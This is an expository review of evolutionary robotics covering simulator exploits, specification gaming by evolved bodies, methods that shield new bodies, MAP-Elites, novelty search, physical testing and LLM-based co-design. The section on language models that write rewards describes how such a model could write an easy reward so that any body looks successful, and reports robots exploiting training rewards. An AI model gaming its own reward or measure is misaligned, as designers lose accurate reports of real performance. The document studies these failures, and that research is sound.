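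Adding random noise to the simulated contacts makes exploits less reliable. *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025) recommends this, and *The value of information and the emergence of communication* credits Jakobi and colleagues with showing that carefully checked simulations with suitable noise reduce the reality gap. Noise should work best against exploits that need exact timing, but it can't replace a suitable time step. In the 20-millisecond example, a block that starts at a random height within one step's travel of the floor still leaves with about 3.4 times its original energy on average.

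*Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* also suggests using a neural network to learn the physics that the simulator leaves out. That could make the simulator more accurate, but the network would have errors of its own. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that learned to play a video game inside a neural network's imitation of it. The program found ways of moving that stopped monsters from shooting fireballs in the imitation but not in the real game.

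### Is this a good way to find bugs?

Lehman and colleagues argue that exploits can make debugging efficient by revealing faults that would otherwise stay hidden. The few-voxel robots support this view, because they led the researchers to correct the time-step rule. Evolution tests many unusual bodies, so nobody has to guess which one will expose a fault. Sims, however, thought that letting creatures find the bugs could be amusing but was a lazy method, and not necessarily the most practical.

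Evolution also mainly exposes the simulator errors that raise the score. An error that makes a good walker slip or fall removes that walker from the population, leaving no strange high-scoring body to prompt an investigation. A simulator could therefore go through many rounds of repairs and still reject designs that would work well in reality.

After researchers fix one error, the program can find another to exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe a search by physicists for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, in which the program placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Dharna and colleagues report a similar case involving simulated hide-and-seek players whose bodies did not evolve. After the researchers stopped the players from running away forever,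 some learned to push ramps through the walls.

The method also depends on someone recognising that the result is wrong. Almost anyone would be suspicious of a few voxels vibrating across the floor, but a plate-shaped swimmer looks reasonable, so an exaggerated drag force could go unnoticed until someone built the swimmer and tested it in water.

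## Can the fitness measure pick the wrong body without being exploited?

Evolution can keep the wrong body even when the simulated physics is right and the fitness measure rewards what the designer wants. The program scores each body with its current controller, so a good body gets a low score if its controller doesn't suit it.

*Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary four-legged robot whose controller swings each leg forward with just enough force for a step. A mutation makes the legs longer. Longer legs could take longer strides, but the controller still applies the old force, which is too weak for them, and the robot loses its coordination. The program compares it with its well-adjusted parent and discards it. A few changes to the controller might have made it faster than its parent.

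A body's potential is the best score it could reach with an ideal controller. Its actual score is lower by the amount its present controller falls short of that ideal. This shortfall is usually larger for a new body than for an old one, whose controller has had many generations to adapt, so selecting on actual scores favours bodies that are already in the population.

A fitness measure can give a low score to a design that could do what the designer wants, which is nearly the reverse of specification gaming. The robot that wins instead may really walk, so a designer who watches it sees nothing wrong.

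### Bodies that stop changing early

*On the Difficulty of Co-Optimizing Morphology and Control in Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2016) measured how soon bodies stop improving. Its soft robots grew in a grid of 7 by 7 by 7 voxels. One CPPN set whether each voxel was muscle, passive tissue or empty, and another set the timing of each muscle voxel. Each mutation changed only one network. The team ran evolution 30 times, for 5,000 generations each, and scored each robot by how far it travelled in 20 muscle cycles.

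In the ten best runs, the bodies had generally taken their final, often simple, shape by generation 100. To find out whether later changes to the body mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment but stopped all body mutations at a chosen generation while the controllers kept evolving. Stopping at generation 25 or later made no significant difference to the final distance. Stopping controller mutations instead significantly lowered the distance when done within the first 100 generations. In the ordinary runs, the final body appeared at generation 558 on average and the best controller at generation 2,926.

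Later body changes may still have helped a little, because the smallest p-value for a freeze at generation 25 or later was 0.06, just above the usual cut-off. The two best runs were also the only ones in the top ten whose bodies changed after generation 1,000, which suggests that better bodies existed but were hard to reach. *The trade-off between morphology and control in the co-optimized design of robots* reports that, in a different system, fixing the body partway through and improving only the controller was almost always worse than continuing to improve both.

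Cheney and colleagues attribute the early convergence to the fact that the controller acts on the ground through the body. Changing the body alters the effect of every command and so "scrambles" the controller, while changing the controller only sends different commands to the same body. They also considered a simpler explanation, that almost any soft body moves well enough on flat ground for a better one to add little. When they penalized muscle to make shape matter more, the bodies became more complex but still settled early, at generation 419 on average, compared with 2,968 for the controllers.

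The difference disappeared when the researchers allowed each muscle only two timings, as in the 2013 soft robots. The last improvements to the body and to the controller then came at about the same time, at generations 665 and 795. This fits their explanation, since a simpler controller leaves less room for a mismatch. But as they admit, choosing between two kinds of muscle is arguably part of designing the body, so the test does not fully separate the body from the controller.

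They also warn that runs that end with different bodies can look like welcome variety when each run has only got stuck in a different place, and they name the 2013 study as an example. That weakens the case for treating its range of gaits as a success. But its robots had the two-timing muscles, and the later experiment found no special difficulty with bodies when robots had those muscles.

### Giving new bodies time to adapt

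A direct remedy is to stop established robots from immediately eliminating new bodies. A fixed grace period is hard to choose because the time a controller needs to adapt depends on the robot and the task. Cheney and colleagues instead give every robot an age, the number of generations since its body last changed. Controller mutations do not reset this age. One robot can eliminate another only if it scores better and its body is no older.

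A robot with newly lengthened legs therefore competes against other new bodies and cannot lose its place to its parent. If it eventually outscores the parent despite having had less time to adapt, the algorithm removes the parent.

The team compared this protection with ordinary selection in a grid of 5 by 5 by 5 voxels, with 30 runs of 5,000 generations each. Robots from protected populations travelled 32.0 voxel lengths on average, against 21.7 without protection. The unprotected runs barely improved after generation 1,000. With protection, a new body started with a lower score than its parent and later beat it about 77 times per run, compared with 1.4 times without.

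The benefit came from giving new bodies time, not from diversity alone, which protection also increases. When the researchers protected new controllers in the same way and left new bodies unprotected, the robots travelled 22.0 voxel lengths, not significantly farther than with no protection at all.

Protection also changed which bodies evolved. Without it, the ten best runs produced variants of a full cube with no limbs, often a shape already in the random starting population. With it, several runs that had started from different bodies ended with the same one, with a front leg and a back leg. Neither treatment penalized material, so some of the boxes that evolve without such a penalty may have won because limbed bodies never got suitable controllers, not because the extra voxels were useful.

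In larger robots, changing one voxel hardly alters the body, so resetting the age after every change would renew the protection for trivial edits. For robots on a 10 by 10 by 10 grid, the researchers reset the age only when more than 20 per cent of the voxels changed, a threshold they chose after trying seven values. With neural-network controllers, robots evolved under this rule travelled 31.3 voxel lengths, compared with 17.2 when every body change reset the age and 13.9 without protection.

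Other researchers give new robots an "infancy" in which they learn before they can reproduce. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* points out that protected robots, by contrast, can reproduce immediately. According to *Real-World Robot Evolution*, protection saves a newcomer from a possibly superior population, while infancy keeps a newcomer's possibly inferior genes out of the population. One drawback of early reproduction is that a body can change again before anyone knows whether the last change was good.

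### Comparing the winners with every possible body

These experiments show that evolution misses good bodies, but measuring how often requires knowing the potential of the bodies it rejected. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* estimates this in a map of 1,305,840 small voxel bodies. For each body, the researchers evolved a population of 20 controllers for 300 generations and used the best score as the estimate, which works out to nearly 8 billion trials in total.

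They then evolved bodies and controllers together with three algorithms, running each 100 times for 10,000 generations. Age-fitness Pareto optimisation (AFPO) shields recent lineages from older ones. MAP-Elites keeps the best robot for each combination of muscle and passive voxel counts. The third algorithm protects new bodies in the way just described. The researchers called a result near-optimal if it fell in the top 30 per cent of the range of scores, and only 308 bodies reached that level.

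| Algorithm | Runs that found a near-optimal robot | Runs that ended on a body one voxel change could improve |
|---|---|---|
| AFPO | 17 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| MAP-Elites | 22 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Protection of new bodies | 13 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

Many runs thus ended with a body close to a better one. The program had probably tried the better body and rejected it, because all three algorithms repeatedly discarded offspring with higher estimated potential than the robots they kept. On average, a body mutation lowered the score much more than it lowered the potential.

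The researchers also let AFPO search over bodies alone, scoring each body by its estimated potential. With half the population and a tenth of the generations, it consistently found near-optimal bodies, so the better bodies were easy to reach once the score reflected potential. Designers don't have these estimates in practice, because making them requires training every body first.

The estimates of potential may be too low for bodies that the longer evolutionary runs never visited. After the initial 300 generations of training, the best body on the map scored 2.35. The longer runs then found better controllers for 94,201 bodies and raised the maximum to 5.87. The near-optimal threshold was 2.53, higher than any score on the original map, so these runs must have visited and improved all 308 near-optimal bodies. Bodies they never visited might be just as good. The evidence about better neighbours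 is more reliable, because further training could only raise a neighbour's estimate.

Protection performed worst here by a small but significant margin, which is surprising after its large success in 2017, although one of its runs found the best robot of all. The researchers suggest that the cause may be their decision to protect a robot after every single-voxel change, without a threshold, but the 2017 experiment with the smaller grid had no threshold either. Stronger competition is a more likely reason, since AFPO and MAP-Elites both maintain diversity and the ordinary selection used for comparison in 2017 does not.

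### One fixed gait for every body

A designer can avoid mismatched controllers by driving every body with the same simple rhythm. In *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, Mertan and Cheney (2024) made all muscle voxels alternate between full expansion and full contraction, so there was no controller to evolve. For comparison, they also evolved bodies together with neural networks that sensed the state of nearby voxels. They tested two terrains, flat ground and an uneven, moving bridge, and two grid sizes, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7, and ran evolution ten times for each combination of terrain and grid size.

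Robots evolved with the fixed rhythm performed significantly better in every setting. The rhythm could have caused this rather than the bodies, so the researchers trained neural networks from scratch for those bodies. In three of the four settings, these robots beat the ones whose bodies and networks had evolved together. Retraining the networks of the jointly evolved robots didn't improve them, so their bodies were holding them back.

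Mertan and Cheney compare the difficulty to a first-mover advantage in business. A body that appears early accumulates controller improvements, and a later body has to compete with it before its own controller has improved. A fixed rhythm removes this advantage because no controller improves.

But a fixed gait is still a proxy, because a body that moves badly with one rhythm might move well with another. Debnath and Choudhury (2026), in *PĀŅINI*, tested how serious this problem is for jointed robots with two to eight legs. They normally scored each body by how far it moved while its joints followed a fixed wave-like signal. Training a controller for each body takes roughly 10,000 times as much computing.

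They ranked 28 bodies by fixed-gait distance and again after training. The rank correlation was 0.007, practically zero. They then corrected an error in how their program attached the limbs and repeated the test on 28 newly drawn bodies and three designs from their own search. On these, the correlation was 0.355 (p = 0.050).

Samples this small give only a rough estimate of a correlation. A standard approximation gives 95 per cent intervals of about −0.37 to 0.38 for the first test and 0 to 0.63 for the repeat. The intervals overlap so much that the increase could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that correcting the limbs made the fixed gait a better proxy. For the corrected robots, the fixed gait could be a nearly useless proxy or a fairly good one.

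The three added designs are a further complication because a search had already selected them for high fixed-gait scores. Debnath and Choudhury also could not recheck the new correlation, because the results for individual bodies stayed on the computing cluster.

Even at face value, 0.355 is too low for choosing between two bodies. Kendall's tau, a related statistic from the same test, was 0.23. Ignoring ties, this means the same body did better with both the fixed gait and the trained controllers in about 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

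The researchers also trained controllers for 672 finished designs from 28 search methods. The methods' rankings before and after training had a correlation of only 0.17, which was not significant. One method produced the same body in all 24 of its runs, and that body ranked poorly with the fixed gait but did best after training. This is one example, but a search that used the fixed gait would probably have discarded that body.

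These results are compatible with the success of the fixed rhythm in soft robots. Mertan and Cheney compared that rhythm with joint evolution, in which a body's score depends on the controller it inherits. A weak proxy that treats every body alike can still do better than a score that favours whichever body came first. The soft robots also had 10,000 generations to adapt to the rhythm, while most of the 31 jointed bodies were drawn at random.

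### Training each body before scoring it

In nested learning, each body trains for a period before the program scores it. This gives new bodies a fairer chance if the training lasts long enough for the scores to rank the bodies correctly.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, describe a body's progress during training with a simple formula:

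score after C rounds = A × tanh(α × C / 3,000)

Here A is the value at which the body's score levels off, and α is how quickly it gets there. The function tanh starts at 0, rises steeply and flattens out near 1. The researchers chose 3,000 rounds because they judged that enough for most of their robots.

Suppose a solid block has A = 8 and α = 15, while a two-legged walker has A = 10 and α = 3. The block learns quickly because it has little to coordinate, but the walker can eventually go farther.

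| Rounds of training | Block | Walker | Body the program keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.1 | 2.0 | Block |
| 500 | 7.9 | 4.6 | Block |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 7.6 | Block |
| 2,000 | 8.0 | 9.6 | Walker |
| 3,000 | 8.0 | 10.0 | Walker |

The other body overtakes the block at about 1,100 rounds. A designer who stopped at 1,000, a common choice for voxel robots, would keep the block and discard a body that could score 25 per cent more. The block's score of 8.0 is accurate and involves no exploit.

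Song and colleagues found this swap in a pair of voxel robots on a box-carrying task. One was ahead at 1,000 rounds but well behind at 3,000. Among 250 high-scoring bodies, learning speed and final level had a rank correlation of only 0.05, so a fast start barely predicts how well a good body will eventually perform.

The team then evolved robots in a 5 by 5 grid for three tasks, with training lengths from 200 to 3,000 rounds. Each setting had five runs of 1,000 bodies each. With short training, selection favoured fast learners, and the robots' average learning speed rose over the generations. Short training also reduced the variety of good bodies. Earlier researchers had interpreted a similar rise in learning speed as a general tendency of evolution, but Song and colleagues argue that it results from stopping the training too soon.

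They treat the ranking after 3,000 rounds of training as the true one, which may still be unfair to the slowest learners. They count training as complete when the score first comes within 5 per cent of its peak, which took about 2,200 rounds on average on two of the tasks. A robot still improving at round 3,000 would also pass this test, because its peak would be its latest score.

### Training only as long as the ranking needs

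Full training is expensive. A run of 1,000 bodies with 3,000 rounds each needs 3 million rounds. Song and colleagues try to reduce this with a method called AdaControl, which works as follows in each generation:

1. The program trains every robot for 500 rounds and provisionally picks the survivors.
2. It fits the formula to each robot's scores so far and estimates how quickly the robot learns.
3. If the survivors learn more than 10 per cent faster than the whole population on average, the program trains every robot for another 100 rounds and picks again.
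4. It stops when the difference falls to 10 per cent or less, or when training reaches 2,000 rounds.

Training averaged 1,064, 610 and 584 rounds per body on the three tasks, 65 to 81 per cent less than the full 3,000. The best robots were about as good as those from full training. The researchers compared them after retraining all the evolved bodies for 3,000 rounds, so the result didn't rely on scores from shortened training.

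In two of the tasks, limits of 4 and 7 per cent on the difference in learning speed led to more training and less varied bodies than a limit of 10 per cent, even though a stricter limit should make the ranking fairer. The researchers suggest that some randomness in the ranking helps to keep different bodies in the population. They chose the 10 per cent limit using the same tasks on which they report the savings, so a new task might need a different value.

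The method also has to estimate learning speed from incomplete data. Early in training, a slow learner with a high final level can look like a faster learner with a low one. After 200 rounds, for example, the walker in the table scores 2.0, and a body with A = 6 and α = 5 scores 1.9. Their curves separate later, but random variation in the scores could still hide the difference at 500 rounds.

### What longer training leaves uncorrected

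Training a controller from scratch doesn't always reveal a body's potential, even over 10,000 generations. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* reports a test of the five top bodies, in which the researchers kept each body fixed and trained a new controller for it ten times, for 10,000 generations each time. For all five, the best controller still came from a run in which body and controller had evolved together. For two of them, the researchers estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that training from scratch would match that result.

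They suspect that driving a series of different bodies helped the successful controllers avoid dead ends. The comparison favors joint evolution, because its results were the best from 300 runs, each with twice the population. Still, the comparison shows that nested learning can also undervalue a good body.

Training also does not change what the fitness measure rewards. For example, the leaning towers of Strgar and colleagues evolved despite nested learning. Longer training could even make gaming more common, because a body that needs precise timing to exploit a simulator error may score poorly with an untrained controller and very well with a trained one.

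## What else keeps evolved bodies close to the designer's aim?

If a program keeps only the highest scorers, one successful cheat can eventually displace every walker in the population. Some algorithms prevent this by keeping the best design of each kind, so that a falling tower competes only with other tall bodies. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best known of these, MAP-Elites.

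The designer chooses a performance measure, such as speed, and a few traits, such as height and weight. Dividing each trait into steps gives a grid in which every cell represents one kind of body, for example tall and light. The program then works as follows:

1. It generates a set of random designs, simulates each one and puts it in the cell that matches its traits. If several designs belong in one cell, only the highest scorer stays.
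2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the design there.
3. It simulates the copy to find its score and its traits.
4. If the matching cell is empty or holds a lower scorer, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the program discards the copy.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the computing budget runs out.

Every occupied cell is equally likely to supply a parent, so a slow design reproduces as often as a fast one. A copy can also land in a different cell from its parent, so a short walker may produce the best tall one.

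The table shows an invented case in which the only trait is standing height and the score is the distance covered in ten seconds. The towers travel half their height, as in the rod calculation.

| Height | Candidates and their scores | Design kept |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Shuffler, 0.3 m; walker, 0.8 m | Walker |
| 1 to 3 m | 2-metre tower, 1.0 m; 2-metre walker, 0.9 m | Tower |
| Over 3 m | 4-metre tower, 2.0 m | Tower |

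Ordinary selection would favour the 4-metre tower over everything else. MAP-Elites also keeps the short walker, which the designer can choose instead. But the fitness measure still decides the winner within each cell, so the tall walker loses to a tower. If the designer had used weight as the trait instead of height, a light tower and the light walker might have shared a cell, and the grid would have lost both walkers. Zardini, Zappetti and colleagues (2021), in *Seeking Quality Diversity in Evolutionary Co-design of Morphology and Control*, call the choice of traits a critical factor for MAP-Elites.

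### Bone as a trait instead of a goal

The 2013 soft robots rarely used their stiff passive material, which the researchers compared to bone. Cheney and colleagues tried many settings and environments to encourage its use, with little success. They could have added a reward for bone to the fitness measure, but Mouret and Clune argue against this because evolution might then use too much bone, and because nobody knew in advance how much would make a good robot.

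They instead made the amount of bone one of the traits in the grid. MAP-Elites doesn't reward bone, but it searches for the fastest robot at each level of bone, so the designer can see how much speed the robots lose at each level.

The experiment used the same voxel space and encoding as in 2013, and the score was the distance covered in 10 simulated seconds. The two axes of the grid were the percentage of the robot's voxels that were bone and the percentage of the space that the robot filled. Each axis had 128 steps, so the grid had 16,384 cells. Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an algorithm that selected for distance alone and with one that also rewarded diversity. They call the data preliminary because only 8, 7 and 5 of the 10 runs they launched for each algorithm, respectively, had finished.

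MAP-Elites filled far more of the grid than the other algorithms, but its best robot was not significantly faster than theirs. In the cells that each algorithm filled, MAP-Elites robots fell further short of the best known robot for the cell, probably because the algorithm had to spread its trials over many more cells.

One column of the grid contained robots that filled about 75 per cent of the space. At 10 per cent bone, the robot had two muscular legs joined by a soft back, and it moved quickly, a little like a rabbit. With more bone, the back stiffened and the legs lost muscle, and the robot came to resemble a slow turtle with a heavy shell. The two-legged gait stayed the same. Robots with more bone were slower at almost every body size, which probably explains why selection for speed had left bone out. A bonus large enough to bring it back would have produced slower robots, and the designer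 would not have known how much the bone had slowed them.

The MAP-Elites grid also preserved what looks like a simulator exploit. Robots that filled about 7 per cent of the space were vertical sheets one voxel wide, and they moved faster than thicker robots because of a quirk in the simulator. On a map coloured by speed, they formed a narrow bright strip between slower neighbours, so the researchers noticed them at once. Mouret and Clune estimate that finding this region with ordinary algorithms might have taken hundreds or thousands of runs.

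It is less clear whether MAP-Elites is also the best way to find one fast robot. In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) evolved robots of up to 20 modules, using the numbers of jointed and rigid modules as traits. MAP-Elites produced faster and more varied robots than two algorithms that selected for performance, and its populations recovered better when the researchers moved them to harder environments. But when Zardini and colleagues worked with soft robots made of rods and cables, an algorithm with no grid beat MAP-Elites at reaching a target. These comparisons measured performance and variety, so they don't show how many cheats each algorithm kept.

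### Dropping the objective

Novelty search goes further and stops selecting for performance. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) gives the reason, which is that the fitness function itself may be misdirecting the search. The program describes each design's behaviour with a few numbers, such as its final position, and selects the designs that behave least like earlier ones. As *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) explains, the score is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours:

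novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Suppose k is 2 and the first three robots finish 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the start. A tower that falls and finishes at 2 metres scores (1.7 + 1.8)/2 = 1.75. Once the program's archive of past designs contains towers that finished at 1.9 and 2.1 metres, another tower at 2 metres scores only 0.1, so the same fall soon stops earning a high score. But a taller tower that finishes at 3 metres reaches a new position, and a simulator error that can throw a body any distance would keep producing new final positions.

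Novelty search does not favour designs that do the job well. A robot that walks 10 metres has no advantage over one that ends up somewhere equally unusual by accident. According to Mouret and Clune, the search stops when a design meets the objective, so the designer still needs a measure of success, which can be as wrong as any other. They also report that the method works badly when there are very many possible behaviours, presumably because the program can keep collecting useless ones. It has still done well on tasks where the obvious measure leads to a dead end. On two such robotics tasks, Lehman and Stanley, who introduced the method, found good solutions faster and more consistently with it than with selection for fitness.

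Novelty search with local competition later brought performance back in a limited form. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) explains that the method rewards a design for its novelty and for the number of similar designs it outperforms. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) recounts that, with virtual creatures, the method produced a single population that ranged from slow, massive quadrupeds to fast, light one-legged hoppers. To survive there, a heavy walker has to outrun other heavy bodies, including any that cheat, but it doesn't have to outrun a hopper.

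### Noise and different ground

A designer can keep one fitness measure but apply it under several conditions, so that a robot can't win by relying on the details of one trial. Suppose a simulator exploit carries a robot 5 metres when a foot lands at exactly the right moment, but doesn't move it otherwise. The exploit works every time in identical trials, but if small random changes to the starting position make it work in only one trial out of ten, its average drops to 0.5 metres, and it loses to a crawler that covers 1 metre every time. If the program scored each robot by its best trial instead of its average, the exploit would still win.

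Noise can also filter designs after evolution. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* describes how researchers who designed robots from living tissue added noise to the control of their simulated designs to see which still worked. The reasoning is that a design that tolerates many disturbances will probably also tolerate the move to reality, which is one more large disturbance. But if the simulator models friction incorrectly, the error is present in every noisy trial. The review acknowledges that simulator accuracy still limits such methods.

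Varying the ground similarly helps against bodies that depend on one kind of floor. The thin legs that Collins and Howard evolved for soil did so badly on gravel that averaging their scores over both surfaces would have ruled them out. Varied terrain is a poor remedy for towers that fall over, because they fall on soil, gravel and carpet alike. A longer trial or a settling period works much better against them.

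### Building the robots

Physical tests avoid simulator errors, at least for the robots that somebody builds. Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs*, simulated all 6,561 (3⁸) arrangements of a 2 by 2 by 2 grid in which each position is empty, passive or muscle. Each robot had a quarter of a second to settle, so that falling forward would not count. Its score was the distance between its starting point and its final position, in any direction.

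The team built 108 of the designs from hollow silicone cubes and tested how nine of them moved, three times each, by pumping air into the muscles. The two designs with a limb scored highest in simulation and in reality, so the reality gap seemed small when judged by score.

However, both real robots moved in the opposite direction from their simulated versions. In one case the simulated robot pushed off with its limb, while the real one used the limb to pull itself forward. The researchers searched for friction settings that would give the right direction for all nine robots and found none, even after they modelled the contact surface more finely. They suspect the cause is the standard friction model, which does not account for the area of contact. The score did not depend on direction, so the team found the error only by comparing the robots' paths.

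Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida used no simulated trials in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*. A robot arm glued together motorised cubes and smaller wooden ones, then carried each robot to a test area, where an overhead camera measured how far it moved in 4 or 8 seconds. Each genome was a list of building steps. The arm built 500 robots across five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots tested on a hard floor, a carpet or soft foam.

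About 96 per cent of the builds succeeded, and the failures scored zero. Fitness among the better robots rose by more than 40 per cent in every experiment. In one of the foam experiments, the average speed of the three best robots rose from 2.8 centimetres per second in the first generation to 6.7 in the last.

The arm limited the bodies much as a simulator would have. Its gripper could hold only 550 grams, which limited each robot to three motors, and each robot had to stay balanced at every stage of building. Two of the experiments ended with very simple bodies that reached only 2.9 centimetres per second. When a person steadied the robots during building, the bodies became more varied and reached 7.2 centimetres per second. That run also started from designs that had done well before, so the higher speed can't be attributed to the steadying alone.

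Physical tests expose designs that rely on simulator errors, but they don't fix a fitness measure that rewards the wrong behaviour. A stack of three motorised cubes and two wooden ones would be 24 centimetres tall, just within the gripper's limit. If its motors tipped it over, its centre would move about 12 centimetres, or 3 centimetres per second in a 4-second test. That would have beaten the average of the three best robots in the first foam generation. A real pole with a heavy head could also somersault like Krcah's jumpers, and it would score highly if the camera tracked only its foot.

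Even a successful physical test covers only the conditions tested. In *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) evolved the leg lengths and gait of a real four-legged robot, selecting for speed and stability as separate objectives. They then lowered the supply voltage from 14.8 to 12 volts, as a draining battery might, which reduced the motors' torque and speed by about 20 per cent. Robots evolved at the higher voltage lost 38 per cent of their speed and 17 per cent of their stability. Evolution at the lower voltage found different legs and gaits that did about as well at low and moderate speeds.

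The main drawback of testing real robots is that researchers can try far fewer designs. Nygaard and colleagues ran 192 trials per experiment, and Brodbeck and colleagues built 500 robots, while a single simulated run can test millions of designs. Results from real trials also vary by chance, so in one experiment Brodbeck and colleagues tested each robot five times and used the median score.

Researchers can run fewer physical trials by building a few robots and using the results to predict which other designs will behave as simulated. The search then favours designs with a small predicted gap between simulated and real behaviour. Nygaard and colleagues warn that this may push the search towards simple movements that are easy to simulate, so the designer may lose good robots along with those that perform well only in simulation.

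### Watching the winners

Krcah's somersaulting poles scored well, and he discovered the problem only when he watched them. A person can see that a falling pole isn't jumping, even without being able to write a formula for jumping.

Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case from geology, where judging the results took more training. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to work out the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The evolved layouts scored very well on a fitness measure that was standard in the field but didn't include an expert's knowledge of rock. An expert immediately rejected the layouts because they showed chaotic piles of angular rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept.

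A person can also choose the parents in each generation by eye instead of using a fitness measure, like the horse breeder in the comparison by Lehman and colleagues. A person would have rejected the towers in the first generation. But this method is extremely slow. One of Sims's runs produced about 24,000 creatures with 10-second trials, so watching them all once would take about 67 hours. Watching the 10 million designs in a run by Strgar and colleagues, with 4-second trials, would take more than a year of continuous viewing.

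At 10 seconds each, watching only the best creature in each of Sims's 100 generations would take about 17 minutes. This seems much more practical than watching every creature, but by the time one that exploits the fitness measure ranks first, its relatives may already fill the population, and the designer may have to correct the measure and start again. MAP-Elites makes inspection harder in one way, because a full grid of 16,384 robots would take about 45 hours to watch at the same rate. But the designer can use the map of speeds to choose which robots to watch first.

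Human judgement is also a proxy for the designer's aim. A judge who picks whatever looks like walking may reject a body that rolls well. The judge may also miss a simulator error behind a body that looks reasonable, as with the plate-shaped swimmers.

### Language models that write the measure

In several recent systems, a language model edits the robot's body and also writes the reward, the formula that a learning algorithm uses to train the controller. This creates a new opportunity for gaming, because a model that wrote an easy reward could make any body look successful.

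*Debate2Create* (Qiu and Cygan, 2025) separates training from selection. One language model proposes changes to the body, and another criticises them and writes rewards. A learning algorithm trains a controller for each pair of body and reward, and the program then ranks all the pairs by one fixed score that the models can't change. Qiu and Cygan say they do this "to reduce specification gaming". Four more language models comment on speed, stability, energy use and novelty, but their comments don't decide which pair wins.

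The separation seems to have helped. In some trials the robots rocked back and forth to collect training reward, and the model that wrote the rewards then added penalties for moving backwards. The best designs scored about 3.2 times as high as the standard body on a four-legged task and almost nine times as high on a swimming task.

The fixed score can still be a bad proxy. It adds up the robot's distance from the starting point at every time step. The leaper in the first worked example lands 5 metres away almost at once and stays there, so its average distance over ten seconds is about 5 metres. The walker, at 0.3 metres per second, averages 1.5 metres. The leaper's lead is therefore larger under this score than under final distance, where it leads by 5 metres to 3. Ending the trial when a robot lands badly would remove the leaper's advantage, but separating training from selection would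 not.

*RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also has a language model write both bodies and rewards, but it selects by distance divided by the robot's volume, to discourage the model from simply making robots bigger. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running task, its robot scored 495,374, compared with 11,975 for the standard human design, but travelled only 136 units of distance, compared with 254. Dividing distance by score shows that the new robot had about one seventy-seventh of the volume. This is a great success if the designer wants to save material, but the new robot is little more than half as good if the aim is a fast runner. On the four-legged task, the paper's robot was both far more efficient and much faster than the standard design, so selecting by this measure doesn't always reduce distance.

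When Qiu and Cygan ran this method under their own score, it got almost nothing on two tasks that require balance. They suggest that the bodies were mechanically unworkable, with some legs thicker than they were long. The designs were within the permitted limits but often could not stand. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and it used a different score from the one Fang and colleagues built their method for.

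In *LACE-CRAFT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models receive video frames of the best robot after each round, along with measurements of its path, and use them to suggest what went wrong. Without this evidence, the final scores on five tasks were between 50 and 94 per cent of those with it. The effect is large on some tasks, but it comes from one search per condition on each task, and Wen and colleagues note that a replay can support several explanations. A higher score also doesn't show that the models recognised cheats, since they may only have got better at raising the score. The team built one robot, which walked indoors, but did not measure how closely it matched the simulation.

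Language models can also write rewards when the body stays fixed. *EvoNav* (2026) does this for robot navigation. It screens the rewards with analytical rules, then with small models that need little compute, and trains full controllers only for the rewards that remain. Each early test is another proxy, but full training gives the designer a chance to find rewards that passed only because those tests were crude.

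These studies mainly report task scores and don't count gamed designs, so it is unknown whether language models make gaming rarer or more common. The systems already produce much of the data needed to find out. If a robot scores highly on a reward but barely moves according to the fixed measure, the reward was probably gamed, and a program could count such cases. Counting the bodies that game the fixed measure itself would be harder, because somebody would have to watch them.

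## How far can the collected cases be trusted, and what do they show about trained AI?

Nobody has counted gamed designs across evolutionary robotics. Most of the famous ones reached the public through one article, which Lehman and colleagues released as a preprint in March 2018 and published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Until then, researchers had mostly shared such stories by word of mouth, for instance as comic relief in talks.

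The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 people. The researchers behind each chosen submission became co-authors, so Sims, Krcah and Cheney all put their names to the article that describes their creatures. After reviewing the anecdotes, Lehman and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

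- misspecified fitness functions, where the measure rewards something other than the aim
- unintended debugging, where evolution exploits a fault in software or hardware
- results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations
- results that resemble something in nature

The last two groups of cases are mostly successes, so only some of the surprises in the collection are specification gaming. All of its stories about robot bodies that evolved to exploit the fitness measure come from Sims, Krcah and Cheney's group.

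An odd body can result from the limits on mutation rather than from the fitness measure, as another of the stories shows. A swimmer that Krcah evolved had a tiny fin on its back with no obvious use. Mutation in his system could shrink or move a body part but never delete it. The fin had begun early in the creature's evolution as a large block. When the block got in the way, a series of mutations shrank it to the smallest permitted size and moved it to where it did least harm.

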